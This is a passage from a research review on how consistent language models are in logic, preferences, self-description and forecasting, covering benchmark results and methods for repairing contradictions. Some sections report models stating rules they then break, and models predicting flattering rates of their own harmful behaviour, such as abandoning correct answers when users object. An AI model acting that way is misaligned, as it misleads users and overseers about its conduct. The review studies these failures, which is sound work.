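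How bad this is depends on what counts as passing a set. If every answer has to be correct, independent errors alone would give a pass rate of about 49% (0.83 to the power of 3.86). GPT-4.1's score of 46.7% would then be close to that baseline, and the gap would not show any special failure of coherence. If the answers only have to be compatible with each other, the baseline is higher, and 46.7% would be a real shortfall.

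Some of the other models provide clearer evidence. The gap between accuracy and set-level score ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points across the 18 models. If errors were independent, the gap for sets of this size would peak at about 46 points, when accuracy is 62%. Independent errors therefore can't explain a gap of 57 points on either definition of passing. Such a gap could arise if most sets contain a type of question that the model usually gets wrong, such as a contrapositive. For example, a model that got exactly one question wrong in every set of four would have 75% accuracy, but no set would be entirely correct.

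LogiConBench tests a related skill, recognising whether statements are compatible. A program generates the statements from logical rules and fills them with randomly chosen words, so general knowledge helps little. In one task, a model receives two to five statements, each marked true or false, and decides whether the marks contradict each other. The strongest of the 14 models tested usually got 85% to 95% of these right.

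Several other models were strongly biased toward one answer. With five statements and no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly accepted 95.1% of the consistent combinations but detected only 2.4% of the contradictions. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had the opposite bias, toward judging combinations contradictory.

In a harder task, the model must list every consistent combination of true and false for a set of statements. The statements "it is raining" and "it is raining and windy" have three: both true, both false, or only the first true. The answer counts as correct only if the list is complete and contains no mistakes. GPT-5 had the best average score, 34%, even with three worked examples that included the reasoning. Grok 4 Fast came next with 12%.

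Listing is harder because the number of combinations doubles with each added statement, so five statements have 32. The table compares GPT-5's results with those it would get by checking each combination separately, assuming the same accuracy as in the easier task and independent errors. All figures from *LogiConBench* are for prompts with worked examples and reasoning.

| Statements | Combinations | Accuracy on one combination | Expected score for full list | Actual score for full list |
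|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 93.2% | 75% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 92.4% | 53% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 93.0% | 31% | 29.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 89.7% | 3% | 15.5% |

Accumulated small errors are enough to explain the low scores with three and four statements. They do not explain GPT-5's low score with only two, where it may have had trouble with the task itself. GPT-5 did better than expected with five statements, so it was probably not checking every combination separately. The comparison is rough because the easier task has equal numbers of consistent and contradictory combinations, while the full list usually does not.

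A model can fail to list all the consistent combinations without contradicting itself, since the statements are not its own. Another LogiConBench task comes closer to testing the model's own output, because the model has to write new statements that fit a set of premises. GPT-5's statements were consistent in 82.6% of cases with two groups of premises, but in only 38.1% with five.

### The effect of reasoning before answering

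Results are mixed on whether writing out its reasoning helps a model notice contradictions. Gu and Chen found that asking GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step raised the share of sets with every answer correct from 60.3% to 61.7%. Switching on the model's built-in reasoning, which OpenAI trains separately, raised it to 85.4%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which always reasons before answering, reached 96.9%.

The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without built-in reasoning, but it failed different kinds of question sets. Reasoning raised its score from 50% to 94% on sets with several layers of negation, such as "Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals?" On sets about "all" and "some", reasoning lowered its score from 92% to 20%. All 119 of its wrong answers there were "cannot be determined", when the correct answer was yes or no. These answers make a set fail without contradicting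 anything. If the researchers had counted only contradictions, reasoning would probably have improved GPT-5.4's score.

In preference judgements, reasoning often made models less consistent. When Liu and colleagues asked models to reason about the summaries before comparing them, the share of five-item sets without a cycle fell from 95.1% to 64.7% for Mistral-7B and from 93.1% to 79.4% for DeepSeek's chat model. They suggest that written reasoning leads a model to apply slightly different standards to each pair. Unlike a logical question with only one correct answer, a comparison of summaries can depend on the standard applied, because a summary can be better in one respect and worse in another.

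*Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* found that reasoning reduced contradictions on deductive questions, where the conclusion follows with certainty, but increased them on abductive questions, which ask for the most likely explanation. The four models in that experiment also contradicted themselves about twice as often when their configuration changed between related questions.

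### Repairing contradictions

Software that detects a contradiction can also try to remove it. BeliefBank did this with rules that people had collected. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) replaced these rules with a second model that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, a task called natural language inference. A solver then chooses the best combination of answers. In one example, a model's most likely answer to two questions was Tbilisi. The second model classified the two answers as contradictory, so the solver changed the first to Kabul.

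*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* applies a similar check to recent models. Its method, Consistency-Guided Decoding, checks a model's answers to related questions for contradictions and revises contradictory answers, without further training. Across 17 models, it raised the set-level score by an average of 6.6 percentage points and accuracy by an average of 2.8 points. GPT-4o's set-level score rose by 19.7 points.

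The gain in accuracy could account for much of the gain in consistency. If a set passes only when every answer is correct, raising accuracy from 83% to 85.8% increases the pass rate expected if errors were independent by about 6.7 points. The same improvement starting from 70% accuracy adds about 4 points. GPT-4o's gain of 19.7 points would require a much larger rise in accuracy or a change in how its errors are distributed across sets.

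*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* describes a separate method, despite the similar name. The model is given a statement and its negation, and the method makes its two answers consistent. If the model answers "unknown", further questions test whether the statement or its negation can be proved. On part of FOLIO, a logic test, the method raised accuracy by 4.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

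Comparing answers two at a time is not enough, but *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) points out that checking every possible group is impractical. Ten answers already form 1,013 groups of two or more. Asking a language model to judge all the answers together is not a good solution either, because its judgements become less reliable as the number of statements grows.

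A solver can check the whole set exactly. Salla and colleagues used theirs to repair answers as well as to score them, and tested the method on 390 cases about subjects such as seating plans, meeting schedules, access rules and medical diagnoses. After every answer, the method works as follows:

1. The solver checks whether the answer, converted into logic, fits the premises and the earlier answers. If so, the method moves on to the next question.
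2. If not, the solver identifies a group of statements that cannot all be true.
3. The model looks at this group and proposes a repair. It can change its latest answer, weaken the logical statement drawn from that answer, or withdraw an earlier answer. The method prefers repairs that leave earlier answers alone.
4. The solver checks the repair. After two failed attempts, the method drops the statement that caused the contradiction and changes the latest answer to "unknown".

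In one example, a model answers that meetings A and B can overlap, and later answers that the room never exceeds its capacity. The premises imply that an overlap would put too many people in the room. The solver detects the contradiction after the later answer, and the model changes its answer about the overlap to "unknown".

The method raised the share of DeepSeek-R1's answer sets in which all the answers could be true together from 56% to 94%, and its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For four other open models, the share rose from between 46% and 55% to between 88% and 92%, and accuracy rose by 4 or 5 points. In a lighter test of all eight open models, the final figures ranged from 88% to 97%.

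Self-consistency decoding with 20 samples raised DeepSeek-R1's figure only to 63%, because it votes on each question separately. It also took 2.75 times as long as answering directly, while the repair method took 1.55 times as long.

Most of the improvement comes from detecting a contradiction and withdrawing an answer. Across the five models, answering directly produced compatible answers in an average of 52% of sets. Replacing any contradictory answer with "unknown" raised this to 84%. Asking the model to repair its answers brought it to 88%, and showing it which statements conflicted brought it to 91%. The three higher figures are for a model working with a solver, and the model's own answers were no more consistent than before.

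In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan propose a way to detect models that avoid contradictions by abstaining. They add the probabilities a model assigns to a statement and to its negation. A total close to zero means the model has committed to neither.

Salla and colleagues checked for abstention by counting "unknown" answers, but the share they report (16–19%) is hard to reconcile with the data they released. "Unknown" is the correct answer to 55% of the questions in that data, according to *Cross-Query Contradiction Benchmark* (2026), which describes it. A model that answers "unknown" 18% of the time could therefore get at most 63% of the questions right (18% plus the remaining 45%). The reported accuracy of 80% to 85% must come from a different mix of questions.

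The wording of some questions may also make consistent answers look contradictory. One case describes five people around a circular table and asks, "Can Charlie sit at position 3?" The official answer is "unknown" because Charlie sits there in some arrangements and not in others. But the literal answer is yes if even one arrangement allows it. A model could correctly answer that Charlie can sit at position 3 and that he can sit at position 2. If the software converts these answers into "Charlie sits at 3" and "Charlie sits at 2", the solver will report a contradiction even though the model's answers were consistent.

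## Does what a model does match what it says?

A model can state a rule correctly and then break it. Tests for this compare two tasks instead of two statements: explaining a concept and applying it, producing an answer and judging it, stating a choice and making it, or predicting an answer and giving it. A mismatch between tasks is harder to interpret than contradictory answers to the same question, because one task may be harder than the other. For example, a person may be able to explain how to juggle without being able to do it. A mismatch is evidence of conflicting beliefs only if the test rules out a difference in skill, which some designs do better than others.

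### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly, but when they asked it to write text in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. When they asked about the result, it recognised that the words did not rhyme. They call such cases "potemkins", after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

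"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that a few well-chosen exam questions, called a keystone, are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of orderly ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

An interpretation f labels every definition or example of a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that matches f* on S matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f* on S but differs from it elsewhere. If models can have potemkin understanding, passing an exam written for people does not show that a model has grasped the concept.

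Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, their average failure rate was 0.55 when classifying examples, 0.40 when writing new ones and 0.40 when editing existing ones. The researchers doubled the classification figure so that guessing would score 1. The models actually got about 28% of those questions wrong, a lower error rate than on the other two tasks.

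Almost all the definitions were correct, so counting only correctly defined concepts excludes few cases. The models' overall error rate when writing examples must be between 38% and 43%, regardless of how they did on the concepts they defined wrongly. So the result mainly shows that defining a concept is much easier for these models than using it.

That could be true of people too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the models make errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. Human scores on the same tasks would be stronger evidence. They also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

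Newer models can still state a rule correctly and then get it wrong when they prepare to apply it. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had five trials in which they had to work out unfamiliar physical rules and then rewrite them in a form they could apply. Claude stated the rules correctly in all five, but in two it dropped or distorted a rule while rewriting them. Five trials are too few to estimate how often this happens.

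### Producing an answer and judging it

Asking a model to judge its own output is a better test for conflicting beliefs, because a consistent misunderstanding does not cause a mismatch between the output and the judgment. For example, a model with the wrong idea of a haiku will write a faulty one and then judge it to be correct.

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for the sum of 7 and 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, and use the term generator-validator consistency for agreement between generating an answer and checking it. A model that approves everything would pass a test that only asked it to confirm its own answers, so they sometimes asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer, which it then had to reject. In other tasks,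 the model had to pick out its own answer from two options in random order. A model that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, scores about 50%.

GPT-3.5 scored 79.1% on average and GPT-4 scored 75.8%, while Alpaca-30B, an openly available model, scored 59.9%. GPT-4's results ranged from 95.3% on factual questions to 52.0% on a task that required it to keep to a persona whose beliefs conflicted with the writing assignment.

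Some of these mismatches can arise because one task is harder than the other. In one problem, the model must change a single number on the left side of 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the total is 52. Changing the 4 to 1 works, but takes some searching to find. A model might offer 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which is 61, and then correctly reject it. The test counts this as inconsistent, although the model may just be better at checking than at searching. The user can still reasonably complain that the model presented its first answer as correct.

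Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B only on pairs of replies that agreed. This raised its consistency from 60% to 93% and made it better at both producing and judging answers, even though the researchers gave it no correct answers to learn from.

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a similar test on the concepts from their main experiment. A model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and then classified it in a separate request. The classification contradicted the first answer in 32% of cases for GPT-4o, but in only 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini. (The paper doubles these rates so that random guessing scores 1.) DeepSeek-R1 had failed 39% of the writing tasks in the main experiment, but because it so rarely contradicted itself here, most of those failures probably come from limited skill or a consistent misunderstanding of the concept. The researchers conclude that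 models represent the same concept in conflicting ways, which fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1.

They also had models write and answer new questions related to exam questions the models had got right, and then grade the answers. The grades conflicted with the answers about 31% of the time. In one case, Claude 3.5 correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked this answer wrong.

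### Writing a proof and checking its steps

The comparison is more direct when both tasks involve the same inference. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether models can prove 300 theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each step in a proof states a conclusion and cites up to five earlier results as premises, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. In one failed proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". When the researchers asked separately whether this inference was valid, GPT-5.2 said no and gave the correct counterexample, in which A16 is true and A15 is false.

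Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this with nine leading models, taking one invalid step from each proof that contained a logical error, 928 steps in all. They report that the models rejected every one of their own invalid steps and gave appropriate counterexamples. On a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard), the models' average ratings of these errors ranged from 1.15 to 1.74. The researchers call this pattern "epistemic instability".

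A lack of logical skill cannot explain these errors, because the same models judged the same inferences correctly. But writing a proof also requires a model to remember what each label refers to, and Gemini 3.1 Pro once cited premise 16 where premise 15 would have worked. Mixed-up labels are a less likely cause when the model writes the formulas out in full, as it did when it derived a contradiction from "A6" and "not A7".

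The perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because the models made logical errors on only about 1% to 4% of proof lines. Random slips at the same rates when judging single steps would have made them miss only about 26 of their 928 errors. Their perfect score suggests that judging a single step is easier than writing one inside a proof, but it does not show that they held a false belief while writing. Having a model write the same proof several times would help to show whether an error is a random slip or one the model repeats.

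### Replacing part of a problem with its answer

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) tests models for compositional consistency, which means that a model's final answer stays the same when the prompt includes the model's own answer to an intermediate step.

For example, the researchers ask the model to evaluate 2 × 3 and, separately, (2 × 3) + (6 / 2). They then replace 2 × 3 in the longer expression with the model's answer to it and ask again. If the model answered 6, the new problem is 6 + (6 / 2). The table shows four possible outcomes.

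| Answer to 2 × 3 | Answer to the whole expression | Answer after the replacement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 9 | consistent |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | inconsistent |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | consistent, but both final answers are wrong |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | inconsistent |

The last row looks coherent, since 8 is the right total if 2 × 3 is 5. Chen and colleagues count it as inconsistent because 2 × 3 is not 5, so their measure partly depends on accuracy.

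The first task used random arithmetic expressions with numbers up to 999 and up to five levels of brackets. GPT-4 and davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, did best but were consistent less than 50% of the time. On a second task, translating questions about US geography into a database language, they were consistent less than 65% of the time. In 90% of the arithmetic failures, the model got the intermediate step right but gave different final answers.

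This design does not control for difficulty, because each replacement removes some of the work. A model that reliably handles two operations but not three will often give different answers to the two versions. Across the models tested, consistency rose roughly in line with accuracy, as we would expect if the difference in difficulty explains the inconsistency.

### Stating a choice and making it

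One way to avoid the problem of difficulty is to use questions with no correct answer. For *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues wrote 1,225 pairs of questions, most of them about opinions and values. One question asks whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate. The paired question asks the model to imagine being a summer camp counsellor and choose between a competitive obstacle course and a team challenge. The model is consistent if its choice of activity matches its stated opinion.

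Guessing would give a score of 0.50. GPT-4-Turbo did best of the 12 models with 0.76, about halfway between guessing and perfect consistency. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.73 and Llama-2-7B-Chat only 0.49. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.79 on the 101 pairs about economics, which have correct answers, and 0.74 on questions of opinion, so its mismatches were about as common on both.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether random variation could explain the mismatches. With the temperature at 0, models mostly gave the same answer across five repeated runs and across five rewordings. The mismatches remained when the researchers wrote three new situations for each of 50 questions.

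The two questions in a pair may not test the same belief. In one pair, the first question is whether making your parents proud has been one of your main goals in life. The second is about a young professional choosing between the prestigious company their parents always dreamed of and a smaller one that suits their own interests. A language model has no parents, so its answer about itself may not match the choice it makes when playing the young professional.

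Xu and colleagues conclude that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, makes the mismatch worse. Their main consistency score does not clearly support this, since it was higher after alignment for three of the five model pairs they compared. They base the conclusion on a second score, which compares the probabilities a model gives to each option. A model that gives every option about 50% scores almost perfectly on this measure, because it shows no preference that could be contradicted.

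This test still uses multiple-choice answers to stand in for a model's actions. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a model's stated rules with its actual replies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated that it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, but then complied when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

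The researchers used reinforcement learning to make the model's stated rules and its behaviour match, by changing either one. After they trained the model to change its stated rules, the rules described its behaviour more accurately, and a second model that used them to predict refusals went from 36% correct to 92%. Training the model to change its behaviour instead cut its failure rate on a set of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%, without making it refuse many more harmless ones. Both methods make the model more consistent, but a model can also be consistent by stating that it will comply with a harmful request.

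A second experiment controls more directly for difficulty. Pres and colleagues trained a model to produce series of flips for 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. They also taught it to state that probability for 50 of the coins, and it learned to do so accurately. For 40 others, it could produce suitable flips, but its stated probabilities were less accurate than giving the same average figure for every coin. The model could state probabilities but had not connected that skill to its own behaviour on these 40 coins. After consistency training, its statements accounted for 65% of the variation in its flips across them.

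### Predicting one's own answers

Chen and colleagues also tested hypothetical consistency, meaning a model's ability to predict what it would answer in another context. They gave a model the start of an encyclopedia passage or a conversation and asked which of five continuations it would write. One was its own, three came from other models, and one was the original text. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three small GPT-3 models did no better, and davinci-003 was right between 26% and 37% of the time, depending on the type of text and the length of the continuation.

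A model could pass this test without using any information about itself. Its own continuation consists of the words to which it assigned the highest probability, so choosing the most natural-sounding option may be enough.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed a test that separates self-knowledge from general knowledge of AI. They studied six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They measured how often each model showed certain behaviours in nine evaluations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and then asked the model to predict those rates. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relation.

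| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
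| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The second and third rows control for difficulty. The model has the same information and must estimate the same rates, and only the subject of the question changes. If it had useful knowledge of itself, it should do better on questions about itself, but it does not. When a model's description of itself is right, this may be because the model behaves like a typical AI assistant.

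The leading models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', although the data cannot rule out a small improvement. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before it.

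## Can consistency reveal errors when nobody knows the right answer?

Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 yet, and no person can reliably judge the moves of a chess engine that beats every human player. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues therefore tested forecasting models and chess engines against rules that people can check. For example, rotating a chessboard with no pawns doesn't change which side is winning, and even a beginner who can't tell which side that is knows this. The researchers mostly used rules without exceptions, so that violating one would always be a real error.

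### Chess engines

The main test used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with superhuman strength. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win) after searching through possible continuations. Fluri and colleagues limited each search to 400 steps, which is enough for superhuman play, and compared its ratings of positions that should be equally good:

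| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirror the position, so that each side gets the other's pieces | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

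A forced move should not change the rating because the player has no choice. A recommended move should barely change it because the rating already assumes the best play. Small differences after a recommended move are not errors, since each move removes a little uncertainty about the result.

Large failures were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The move let White force checkmate, and Leela put Black's chance at 0% in the resulting position.

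The rows of the table are not directly comparable. The boards without pawns were random arrangements of eight pieces, which rarely occur in real games, while the other positions came from master-level play.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Raising the search limit eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 steps, cut failures on recommended moves by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the failure.

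Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately. Their program started with 1,000 random positions, kept those whose ratings changed most when it rotated the board by 180 degrees, and combined and altered them over up to 20 generations. With Leela at 1,600 steps, 0.09% of the positions it examined had ratings that differed by more than 0.75, compared with 0.01% in random search. But differences above 0.05 were less common than in random search (8.9% against 15.0%). Deliberate search is therefore useful for finding severe errors, but its failure rates do not measure how often errors occur in normal use.

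Playing strength does not fully determine consistency. The researchers adjusted two versions of Stockfish, another leading engine, to play about as well as Leela. The version with hand-written evaluation rules had fewer large failures than the neural network version, but it searched about 50 times as many positions. When they limited both versions to the same amount of search, the advantage disappeared.

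### Forecasts and legal judgments in 2023

The other experiments from 2023 used language models that are now old. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about future events and counted a violation as strong if its score was above 0.2:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Differently worded versions get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
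| Quantities such as the total number of people who have climbed Everest never fall over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 seems to have made little progress on Bayes' rule, but the threshold was much stricter there. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 counts as a strong inconsistency, compared with 0.2 for negation.

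Random variation explains only a small part of these results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times in identical words, the answers differed strongly in about 6% of cases, compared with 30.8% when the wording changed.

They also told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and consider it before answering. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose to 17.3% and violations of Bayes' rule to 68.6%. Each rise amounts to only five more sets of questions, so this is weak evidence of harm. The results suggest, though, that reducing violations of one rule doesn't necessarily reduce violations of others.

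In the legal experiments, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether 1,560 defendants should get bail, then made each defendant's criminal record slightly better or worse. A worse record should never lead to a more lenient decision. GPT-3.5 broke this rule for 78 defendants (5%). Only 10 of these cases involved a switch between yes and no, and the rest involved an undecided answer.

A model based on BERT predicted whether court cases involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the model's prediction only when that prediction was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. As in chess, looking for weak points revealed failures that random tests mostly missed.

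### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

A separate score for each rule makes it hard to say whether a negation error is worse than an error on Bayes' rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, solved this by measuring every violation as a profit. They tested ten rules, in which F(P) is the probability that a forecaster gives to event P:

| Rule | Requirement |
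|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q |
| And | F(P and Q) is no more than F(P) or F(Q), and no less than F(P) + F(Q) − 1 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is no less than F(P) or F(Q), and no more than F(P) + F(Q) |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
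| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| Chained conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

We can treat the forecaster's probability for an event as the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If it gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to the opposite, a bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor owes $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Making a guaranteed profit this way is called arbitrage.

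At fixed prices, the bettor could repeat the trade forever and make an unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from q to p earns ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not, where a negative figure is a loss. The arbitrage score is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. For negation, if a = F(P) and b = F(not P), it is:

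score = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Two examples show how the score works:

- For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, it is −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30), or about 0.010.
- For probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01, it is −2 ln(√0.8811 + √0.0011), or about 0.057.

The sums, 1.1 and 0.9, are both 0.1 away from 1, but the second score is more than five times the first. A probability of 0.89 for an event implies 0.11 for its opposite, which is eleven times the 0.01 that the forecaster gave. An error like that matters to someone insuring against a rare disaster.

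In the first example, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns 0.010 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues based their threshold on this example, counting any score of at least 0.01 as a violation. By that standard, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, broke the negation rule in 52% to 58% of cases.

### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be right?

To test whether these scores predict accuracy, Paleka and colleagues used questions whose outcomes were known but came after the models' training data ended. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

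The table shows the correlation between arbitrage scores and Brier scores for some of the rules. A positive correlation means that forecasters with fewer or smaller violations tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
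| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rules may be more informative because they are harder to satisfy with answers that ignore the events. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

The 0.92 is the highest of the 40 correlations that the researchers report for single rules, across two question sets and two ways of scoring violations. It is the only one above 0.9, and the highest of so many results is probably partly luck. The sample was also small, starting with 15 forecasters built from only eight models, some of which appeared both with and without written reasoning. With 14 fully independent forecasters, an observed correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.86.

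Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model without reasoning, because very poor forecasters could have inflated the correlation. The exclusion makes the test stricter, but it also limits how people can use the result, because someone testing forecasts about 2040 cannot know in advance which forecasters are better than chance.

Better models may also be more consistent and more accurate without either causing the other. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two question sets. The combined consistency score correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49.

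### Making a forecaster consistent

If consistency made forecasts accurate, enforcing it should improve them. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects the forecasts of another model, in this case GPT-4o-mini:

1. The program writes one or more related questions, such as the negation of the original.
2. GPT-4o-mini gives a probability for each question separately.
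3. The program calculates the prices to which a trader would move these probabilities, which satisfy the rule, and returns the one for the original question.

This does not guarantee consistency, because the program corrects each question using a different set of related questions. If three successive paraphrases get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the first becomes about 0.55 and the second about 0.65. The researchers therefore applied the correction up to four times. The table gives the results after four rounds on the news questions:

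| Rule enforced | Average violation of that rule | Average violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing a rule improves consistency with that rule but does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. Enforcing the negation rule is the clearest case, because the average violation of the conditional rule more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131, and the forecasts became less accurate.

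This is possible because the trader's guaranteed profit applies to the whole set of questions, and some forecasts in the set can get worse. Suppose a model misreads the word "not", as GPT-3.5 often did in 2023, and gives 0.9 to both an event and its opposite. The correction moves both to 0.5. If the event happens, the forecast for the opposite has improved a great deal, but the forecast for the event has become much worse. ArbitrageForecaster returns the forecast for the event.

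The expected evidence rule is a partial exception. Enforcing it reduced the average violation of all ten rules and slightly improved the Brier score. But it also made the model forecast several additional events, and the researchers did not compare it with a model that simply considered those events before answering. The improvement may come from the extra information rather than from consistency.

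### Forecasters in 2025 and 2026

AI forecasters have since come close to the best human ones. Professional forecasters still beat the AI bots in Metaculus's tournament in early 2026, but their lead had almost disappeared. That July, the team that runs the ForecastBench benchmark concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI likely does as well on the benchmark as people with exceptional forecasting records.

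Recent models still give incoherent probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 of them, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges can be combined to form 14 events, and they asked about each event in a separate request.

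They checked all 14 probabilities together, rather than one rule at a time, by calculating the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from any combination of them, per dollar staked at fixed prices. This profit equals the amount by which at least one probability must change to make the whole set coherent. By this measure, the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) are equally bad, because each gives a profit of 0.05.

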